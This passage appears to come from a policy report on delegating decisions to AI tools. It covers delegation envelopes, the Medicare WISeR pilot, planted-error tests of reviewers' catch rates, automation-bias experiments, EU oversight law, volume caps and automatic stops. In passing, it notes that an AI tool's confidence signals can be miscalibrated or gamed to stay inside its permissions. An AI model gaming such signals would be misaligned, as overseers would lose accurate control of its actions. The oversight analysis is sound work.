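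The third row shows that the small scale of the trial adds nothing to the average in this example, but it reduces the worst loss from 150 to 15. That matters a great deal if the loss means families go without rent money. The averages match only because the odds make the first period break even. If the tool had a 70% chance of being good, the trial would average less than starting with full use (72.5 compared with 95). At 50%, it would average more (47.5 compared with 25).

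The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the trial always shows correctly whether the tool is good or bad. If it were right only 80% of the time, for good and bad tools alike, its value would drop from 60 to 36. An office can make a trial more informative by planning how it will judge the results.

The other assumption is that stopping is free. An office that lets its experienced reviewers go, or signs a long contract, may have to pay a lot to go back to its old way of working. If stopping costs 100, the trial is worth only 20. If it costs 150, the trial is worth nothing, because the office would lose as much by dropping a bad tool as by keeping it. Managers who plan to fund a tool by cutting the staff it replaces should count this cost before they start.

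### Delegation envelopes

Once the office has sorted its decisions, it needs to turn the list into permissions. Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four checks: the agent has understood the task, it relies on evidence the organisation accepts, it follows a permitted procedure, and it has the authority to act. The agent must ask about actions at the edge of the envelope, and must either refer those outside it to a person or do nothing.

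Their example is an agent that rebooks business travel after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must check the current travel policy and airline availability data less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits, it may place a temporary hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It must refer international trips and possible visa problems to a person.

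In practice, software often can't be certain that an action passes all four checks. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define an envelope in terms of probability. An action *a* is inside it if

Pr(*a* passes all four checks) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and *α* is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one in Aghion and Tirole's model.) Correcting the layout of a letter may need only modest confidence, while a medical recommendation needs a great deal.

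They leave the shape of the threshold open, but a simple calculation gives one. Suppose a right action gains 1 and a wrong one costs *H*, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Acting with a probability *p* of being right is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)·*H* > 0, or

*p* > *H* / (1 + *H*)

If a mistaken payment does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the tool should approve a payment only when the probability that it is correct is above 80%. If a mistaken refusal does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that the refusal is correct needs to be above 99%. When this ratio of harm to good, *H*, reaches a million, as it might for some military strikes, the threshold is about 99.9999%, which no realistic test record could establish.

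The rule depends on the accuracy of the probability it uses. A tool that reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time will act on many cases it should have passed to a person. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such signals can be badly calibrated or gamed. They offer no data, and both are executives at a company that develops tools of this kind, so their proposal describes how to write permissions down but is not evidence that agents will stay within them.

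Safin and Balta describe a small practical case, a document-sorting agent used by a public body. At first, an expert had to approve every email before it was sent. As the agent became more accurate, the public body dropped that step, and the agent now sends documents on its own unless its confidence falls below a set level. Safin and Balta don't report error rates from before and after the change, so the case shows that a public body can run such an arrangement, but not how well it works.

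Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A company may let an employee draft some payments and approve others, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. The claims office would face the same risk if its tool could both update a claimant's bank details and release her money. Each task is routine, but a tool that did both could send a month's benefit to a stranger. The envelope needs limits on sequences of actions as well as on single actions.

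### Permission to approve but not to refuse

The claims office's table suggests letting the tool pay renewals but requiring a person to decide every refusal. California applied a similar rule to health insurers with SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025 (Fenwick, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*). Insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary and refuse to pay if they think it is not. Under the Act, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (text as enacted, in AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024).

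This rule is modeled on one for people. Under the same section of the law, an insurer's ordinary staff may approve a doctor's request, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse or modify it. The Act treats software rather like ordinary staff, but it doesn't expressly say that a tool may approve care, and one sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. An insurer that wanted fully automatic approvals would have to argue that this sentence concerns only refusals, as the rest of the provision suggests.

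Under the Act, the professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, so clicking "agree" on the tool's output isn't enough. The ban also covers delay, so an insurer can't let the tool leave difficult requests in a queue and claim that it has refused nobody. Insurers have five business days for most decisions once they have the necessary information, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. Notices of refusal to patients in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, must explain how to ask for aid to continue while a hearing is pending, which in effect lengthens the correction window.

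The case for automatic approval is weaker when wrong approvals do serious harm. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* reports that 7.3% of payments in traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans, were improper in 2026, a total of $34.0 billion. That figure includes claims with missing paperwork and is not an estimate of fraud. Still, a tool that may only approve claims is an attractive target for anyone who learns which claims it approves. A wrong approval in medicine may also be impossible to undo, as with an unnecessary operation. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 early deaths among Medicare patients. An office should apply the reversibility test to approvals and denials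 separately before it assumes that approval is safe.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, wrote that document to recruit companies for a pilot called WISeR. Since 1 January 2026, providers in six states have had to seek approval before providing certain services or face a review before Medicare pays. Six private companies do the reviews with the help of AI, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. The services include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare had reason to look at skin substitutes, whose average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

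On paper, the pilot follows much of the method described so far. CMS sorted by harm, excluding emergency care and any service for which a substantial delay would put patients at substantial risk. It also restricted the tool in one direction by requiring licensed clinicians to make every recommendation not to pay, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025), published when CMS announced the plan.

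But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies receive a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this makes the subordinate's preferred choice less likely to serve the superior. CMS reduces the pay of companies that score badly on quality, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

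That last safeguard, the appeal, is available only if the provider performs the procedure anyway and then submits a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). If a clinic doesn't operate because it won't risk the cost, there is no claim to appeal and the error may go unnoticed. Providers can also resubmit a request to have it reviewed again, which for many patients is the only correction that could arrive in time. CMS collects figures on how often resubmission changes the decision.

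Early figures from Texas don't show whether providers were sent refusals before a human reviewed their requests. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after human review, according to a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported by Healthcare Dive. If the first figure is what the software approved before any clinician looked, the rule was working, because the software approved the easy cases and people approved another 22 in every hundred. If the companies had already refused those 22 requests, then 22 of the 38 initial refusals in every hundred were wrong or at least premature.

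Delays are better documented. In February 2026, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. CMS found that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. Both companies blamed or acknowledged problems with the launch and said they had fixed most or all of them. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. As Hanson points out, the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care.

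Approving a treatment after first denying it cannot undo the patient's wait. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that a Vietnam veteran in Washington, whose back pain left him unable to walk, waited three weeks for an answer about a steroid injection and was turned down. He got approval four weeks later, after seven weeks of waiting. The source campaigns against the pilot, and one case cannot show how common such waits are.

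The pilot reduced steroid injections by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5% over its first six months, compared with other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers could not say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A fall in use does not prove harm, since an earlier Medicare scheme that required approval for repeated ambulance trips had no measurable ill effect on patients, according to an evaluation that CMS cites. CMS would learn much more from following a sample of refused patients for a few months than from the totals.

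Critics also expect automation bias among the busy clinicians, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. An organisation can test whether human review catches a tool's errors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

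Stopping the pilot has proved difficult. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead kept the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026.

For the invented claims office, WISeR is a warning about queues. Suppose the tool would pay 1,500 of the 1,600 daily renewals and hold or refuse the other 100. Under an approve-only rule, those 100 join the 400 disputed claims that people already decide each day. At a little over seven minutes each, 500 claims need ten reviewers, and the office has eight. If it hires nobody, the queue grows by 100 claims a day. After 40 working days it contains 4,000 claims, and a new claim waits ten working days for a reviewer. Rent comes due during that wait, so the tool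 in effect refuses the claims it doesn't approve.

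## Testing whether human review catches errors

A rule that sends refusals to a person, like California's for health insurance, helps patients only if that person notices when the tool is wrong. An organisation can test this by measuring its reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they correct. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that reviewers can introduce errors, so an organisation needs to know how often its reviewers change a correct recommendation to a wrong one.

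Suppose that reviewers in the invented claims office correct 40% of the tool's wrong recommendations and wrongly change 0.1% of its correct ones. The tool makes 20 wrong recommendations a day, of which the reviewers fix eight and miss 12. They also wrongly change about two of the 1,980 correct ones. The office therefore makes about 14 wrong decisions a day with review and 20 without it.

### Why the override rate is not enough

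Most organisations can easily find out how often staff overrule a tool, because the software records it. But the override rate adds together good and bad overrides:

override rate = *c·r* + *w*·(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the catch rate, and *w* is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. Very different teams can have the same override rate, as this invented comparison shows.

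| Reviewers | Overrides a day | Errors fixed | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect team | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A team that overrules at random | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| The claims office | 10 | 8 | 2 | 14 |

The perfect team and the random team both overrule 1% of recommendations. The claims office overrules half as many and does much better than the random team.

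A low override rate is equally hard to interpret. Polish case-workers changed fewer than 4% of profiles. If the tool put 3% of people in the wrong group, the case-workers could have corrected every mistake, but if it put 20% there, they missed at least four mistakes in five. A high rate doesn't show that review works either, since most of the bail judges who often overruled their tool made worse decisions than it would have.

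### How to measure the catch rate

Airports test their screeners directly with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fake weapons and other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times, then shows the screener whether she spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a way to keep people alert when real errors are rare.

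A claims office could copy some closed claims, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and put them in the reviewers' queue. The software would have to block any payment or letter on a test claim. Planting five a day would raise the number of errors reviewers see from 20 a day to 25, and would give the office 100 results after four working weeks. If reviewers corrected 40 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be roughly 20% to 60%, which is too wide to be much use.

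The planted errors need to resemble the tool's real ones. A refusal addressed to the wrong person is easier to spot than a misread diagnosis date. The office can collect realistic examples from appeals and complaints. It also has to keep planting errors, because reviewers are likely to be more careful when they expect tests, so a catch rate measured during a test month may not last once the tests stop.

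Planted errors can't reveal a type of mistake that nobody has thought of. To find those mistakes, the office needs another officer to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's recommendation or the reviewer's answer. The sample must include claims on which the tool and the reviewer agreed, because every error the reviewer missed is among them.

This method is slow when errors are rare. At a 1% error rate, the office would have to decide 10,000 claims again to find about 100 errors. One officer, spending a little over seven minutes on each claim, would need 200 working days. The tool gets 4% of disputed claims wrong, so if the office sampled only those, it could find as many errors in 2,500 claims and 50 days, but the result would apply only to disputed claims.

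The second officer makes mistakes too. In the earlier example, people wrongly decided 16 of 1,600 renewals and the tool wrongly decided four. If a second officer went through those renewals again, she would disagree with the tool about 20 times, and about 16 of those disagreements would come from her own mistakes. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the tool.

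Finally, the office should log every override and later determine whether it was right. This is the easiest way to estimate how many correct recommendations reviewers wrongly override, but it reveals little about the errors they miss. The claims office's log would show that eight overrides in ten were right, but it would omit the 12 errors that nobody overruled. The office should also ask reviewers to give reasons for a random sample of their approvals, so that agreeing with the tool isn't always less work than overriding it, as it was in Poland.

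Where time allows, a reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the tool's. The office can then count how often she changed a right answer to the tool's wrong one, which a record of approvals alone would not show. EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage doctors to record their own answers first.

### How often people correct wrong advice

Researchers have measured something close to the catch rate by giving people wrong advice on purpose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a brief explanation.

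In the first experiment (359 participants), people with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant gave more wrong answers.

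The assistant made errors that people often make unaided, so some of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the damage than the 79.8% figure.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle and the rest had none. The limit barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with it, 74.6% without). People followed right advice less often under the limit (67.4% with it, 80.3% without), but the experiment found no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

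Time pressure looks more harmful when Shaw and Nave pool all their experiments. Among people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer, those with a time limit rejected it and found the right answer 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than those without one. They more often rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong. They were also more likely to accept it, though that estimate is imprecise. An override helps a claimant only if the reviewer has time to work out the correct decision.

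A third experiment, with 450 participants, tested a remedy. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed right advice slightly more often. Because the payments and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which worked. Feedback is easier for an office to copy, since planted errors produce it automatically.

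Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%, more than twice as many. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would have found almost no difference between the two groups.

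| Who received the wrong advice | Share they corrected |
|---|---|
| Puzzle-solvers, all experiments | 19.7% |
| Puzzle-solvers with 30 seconds | 6.2% |
| Puzzle-solvers with payments and feedback | 37.1% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% |

These figures don't predict the catch rate in any particular office. Solving puzzles differs from casework, and the radiologists' AI was simulated. The advice was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate, about half the time for the puzzles and 12 times in 40 for the mammograms. Reviewers who see one error in a hundred have less reason to stay suspicious, so they may well catch a smaller share of the errors.

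Training doesn't reliably enable reviewers to catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in each group used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

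Doctors who received AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show how well they would have done without it. It also can't show how often doctors caught the errors, because it scored their reasoning and did not count corrections.

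*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial, tested warnings on 72 doctors with AI training. They worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light that combined accuracy ratings from three AI models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The true gain could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9, so the trial supports trying such warnings but not relying on them.

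Explanations may even make reviewers worse at catching errors. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software gave wrong advice with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An office that adds explanations to its tool should therefore measure the catch rate again.

These experiments don't show whether people and AI together make better decisions than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined that question across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do well on creative work and on tasks where people were better than the AI, as MIT Sloan explains.

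The useful comparison for an office deciding whether to add a reviewer is between the tool with review and the tool alone. If the tool is better than the staff at renewals, the average result suggests that review may make renewal decisions worse. The newer puzzle experiments, which used a chatbot, are consistent with at most a small benefit. In the first experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, and participants who used it averaged about 51%.

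### When prior review is worth its cost

Prior review pays when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Reviewers fix errors in *c·r* of all cases and introduce them in *w*·(1 − *r*). If each error does *H* of harm, and reviewing a case costs *K* including the cost of delay, review is worthwhile when

(*c·r* − *w*·(1 − *r*))·*H* > *K*

In the invented claims office, reviewers fix errors in 0.4% of claims (0.4 × 0.01) and introduce them in about 0.1%, so review prevents roughly three wrong decisions per thousand claims. Reviewing a claim costs £2. If a wrong decision does £2,000 of harm, review is worth about £6 per claim, three times its cost. If a wrong decision does £200 of harm, review is worth about £0.60 per claim, and the office loses £1.40 on each. Review breaks even when a wrong decision does about £660 of harm.

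In the £200 case, even a reviewer who caught every error and introduced none would save only £2 per claim, just enough to cover her cost. At £2,000, review breaks even with a catch rate of about 20%, roughly what the inexperienced radiologists achieved. The office would have to measure its own reviewers' catch rate to know whether they reach that level.

Averages across all claims can also mislead. Suppose the reviewers catch and spoil recommendations at the same rates for renewals and disputed claims.

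| Claims per day | Tool's errors | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Value per claim at £2,000 | Value per claim at £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 renewals | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | about £0 | about £0 |
| 400 disputed claims | 16 | 6.4 | 0.4 | about £30 | about £3 |

Reviewing renewals has no benefit here, however serious the errors, because reviewers introduce as many as they fix. Reviewing disputed claims pays even at £200. If the office stopped reviewing renewals, its staff would also have five times as long for each disputed claim.

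An office should repeat this calculation when a supplier improves the tool. At this catch rate, review does more harm than good once the tool's error rate falls below about 0.25%, even without counting reviewers' pay.

The formula uses one value for harm, which is unrealistic when wrong payments and wrong refusals have different consequences. Suppose the reviewers mostly stop overpayments worth £200 but sometimes turn a correct payment into a refusal that does £2,000 of harm. They would prevent £0.80 of harm per claim and cause almost £2. Cautious reviewers who want to avoid blame for overpayments could easily produce this result.

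*H* should also include only the harm that later review could not undo. This is most of the harm from a wrong refusal, but little of the harm from a mistaken renewal payment.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Laws that authorise automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

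A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The court's reasoning resembles the distinction between formal and effective authority.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used to assess eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations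 that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

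Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could write a careful oversight procedure without knowing whether it works. The EDPS guidance, which is practical and does not interpret the law, describes twelve mistaken assumptions that lead to ineffective procedures of this kind.

| Mistaken assumption | Example that EDPS gives |
|---|---|
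| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon's medical chatbot missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
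| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override the system | Polish case-workers had too little time, training and guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians choosing antidepressants |
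| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM Watson's advice on cancer |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a violence risk score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when her car killed a pedestrian |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Robodebt staff had targets that favoured volume over accuracy |

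Some of the examples are better evidence than others. The Boeing crashes are a poor test of teamwork between people and machines, because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. But the list is a good guide to what an office should investigate when its catch rate is low. If reviewers notice planted errors but approve them anyway, more training in spotting errors won't help. They may lack the authority to disagree, or fear what will happen if they do.

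Reviewers' intentions are the hardest to test. EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers who correct factual errors may therefore still approve a discriminatory recommendation that suits their employer. An office should plant some unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones.

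### Should a person review every case?

Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues in *The red flag for AI?* (2026) against requiring a human check before each AI decision. His title refers to a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He thinks the checks would waste AI's speed in a similar way. He also argues that reviewers look for mistakes one at a time, whereas the distinctive danger of AI is the same mistake repeated across many cases. He thinks testing before launch, live monitoring and automatic shutdowns would control that danger better. He would keep prior human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone.

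The catch rates above largely support the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* against relying on review of individual decisions. Such review can also give managers a false sense of security. EDPS warns that they may neglect testing because they expect staff to catch whatever goes wrong.

Palmer suggests that a different AI model could check the first one's work, which would be cheap. If a machine check cost 5p and had the same catch rate and rate of spoiled recommendations as the claims office's reviewers, it would save more than it cost even if each error caused only £200 of harm. But two models may make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data, and Palmer gives no figures on how often this happens. The office should test a machine reviewer with planted errors too.

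People concerned with rights and accountability reply that a good average does not help the person whose case went wrong. The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of the world's data-protection authorities, resolved in 2025 that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful or effective if people can seek a remedy only after they have felt the decision's effects. The European Data Protection Supervisor has similar doubts about checking a sample of decisions afterwards, because the harm may already have happened and nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. If the tool works badly for a small group, a random sample may contain too few people from that group for anyone to notice.

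Accountability is a weaker reason to review every case. Naming a reviewer for each decision identifies someone to blame, but that person may be a clerk who had 86 seconds and no realistic chance of finding the error. The EDPS compares this with the way investigators blame "pilot error" for crashes that also have causes in training and design. The manager who set the clerk's time limit should be accountable for the share of errors caught.

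The two sides disagree less than they appear to, mostly about how many decisions count as serious. Palmer accepts prior review where a decision seriously affects someone, and the rights argument is strongest in those cases. That argument is much weaker for an approved renewal, where the claimant gets what she asked for and loses nothing if no human checks it. Sorting decisions by harm and reversibility puts refusals in the serious group, but not most renewal payments.

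When reviewers check a refusal, however, they usually see the same documents as the tool, so they can't catch an error caused by a missing document. In both Robodebt and Michigan, the people accused often knew facts that the agency did not. An office could tell the claimant about a proposed refusal, give the reason, and continue her payments while she replies. This would respect her right to be heard and might catch errors that no reviewer could find. The office can also measure this by counting the proposed refusals it withdraws after a reply and checking a sample of those that received no reply.

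## Setting limits on speed and volume

A catch rate measures how well reviewers handle the errors a tool normally makes. It is a poor guide to what happens when the tool suddenly gets worse and repeats one fault in every case where it applies, because the damage then depends on how many decisions the tool makes before somebody notices. Robodebt sent out as many letters in a week as Australian officials had previously checked files in a year. At the same error rate, a week's delay in stopping the scheme did as much damage as a year's delay would have done before. An office therefore needs limits on speed and volume as well as on the kinds of decision it delegates.

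### How many claims eight people can check

The eight reviewers in the invented claims office have 2,880 minutes a day between them, or about 86 seconds for each of the 2,000 claims. If a proper check takes three minutes, they can check 960 claims a day, and the office has to decide how to handle the other 1,040.

| Way out | Reviewers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tool only 960 claims | 29 | Staff work through the other 1,040 by hand |
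| Check 960 and let the rest through | 8 | 1,040 decisions a day take effect unchecked |
| Hire enough staff to check every claim | 17 | Every claim gets three minutes |
| Hold each decision until someone has checked it | 8 | The queue grows by 1,040 claims a day |

If the office gives the tool fewer claims, it must decide the rest by hand, which takes a little over seven minutes per claim. It might do better to reduce the number of claims. If renewals fell due every two years instead of every year, the office would have 1,200 claims a day and could check them all with ten reviewers, although some overpayments would run for longer. A delay adds no reviewer time, so it helps with a busy week but not with a permanent shortage of reviewers.

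Selective review needs no new staff, but it depends on choosing the right claims. Suppose reviewers who have 86 seconds per claim catch 40% of the tool's 20 daily errors, or eight. If they instead spent three minutes on each of 960 randomly chosen claims, they would see about 9.6 errors and have to catch 83% of them to do as well. If they reviewed all 400 disputed claims and 560 of the renewals, they would see about 17.4 errors and need to catch only 46%. That looks achievable with twice as long for each claim, since people under time pressure tend to correct fewer errors. To confirm it, the office would have to plant some errors and measure how many the reviewers catch.

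The same arithmetic gives a standing limit. The tool may issue no more decisions that need prior review than the staff on duty can check:

daily limit = reviewer-minutes available ÷ minutes per check

If two reviewers are ill, the limit falls from 960 to 720. Without such a rule, the tool keeps its usual pace and the remaining reviewers work faster.

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of extra wrong decisions an office makes before it finds and stops a fault:

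exposure = volume × rise in error rate × detection time

Suppose a faulty update raises the claims tool's error rate from 1% to 3%, and the office takes five days to notice. At 2,000 decisions a day, the exposure is 2,000 × 0.02 × 5, or 200 wrong decisions on top of the 100 expected at the old rate. A cap of 400 automated decisions a day would have reduced the exposure to 40.

The cap works only if the office keeps auditing the same number of decisions each day. Many offices audit a fixed percentage instead. A cap of 400 would shrink their daily sample to a fifth, so they would need about five times as long to collect the same evidence of a fault.

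| Arrangement | Faulty decisions taking effect for | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 a day, no delay | 5 days | 200 |
| Cap of 400, same daily audit sample | 5 days | 40 |
| Cap of 400, audit sample cut to a fifth | 25 days | 200 |
| 2,000 a day, each decision held for two days | 3 days | 120 |
| Cap of 400 and a two-day hold | 3 days | 24 |

A two-day hold on decisions reduces exposure because the office can cancel those still waiting when it finds a fault. This works only if the office audits decisions when the tool makes them, not when they take effect. Holding a renewal does the claimant no harm if her old award is still being paid, but holding a first payment uses up two of the 14 days before her rent is due.

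A permanent cap of 400 claims a day would require 32 people to decide the other 1,600 by hand. For an update, the office could instead run the new version on 400 claims a day, leave the old version to handle the rest, and draw the whole audit sample from the new version's decisions. This would lower the office's exposure without extra staff.

Caps and holds give a person time to notice a fault. An automatic stop halts the software without human action when a count passes a preset limit. The claims tool normally holds or refuses about 100 renewals a day, so the office might set the limit at 130, a level that ordinary variation would rarely reach. If the faulty update wrongly refused 40 more renewals a day, the stop would trip on the first day. If it wrongly refused 20 more and wrongly paid 20 that it should have held or refused, the count would stay near 100 and the tool would keep running.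 Because an automatic stop reacts only to faults that change the count, the office would still need auditing.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The software was ordinary trading code, not AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

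Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. A function called Power Peg used to do this, and a counter stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. When orders for the programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.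 Without meaning to, it ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and having sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time. This did little to limit its exposure, because the programme that would use the code had not opened yet. An office that tries a new version on part of its workload has to make sure the version is deciding real cases during the trial.

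Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, the firm's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. No person could have reacted in time, so only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

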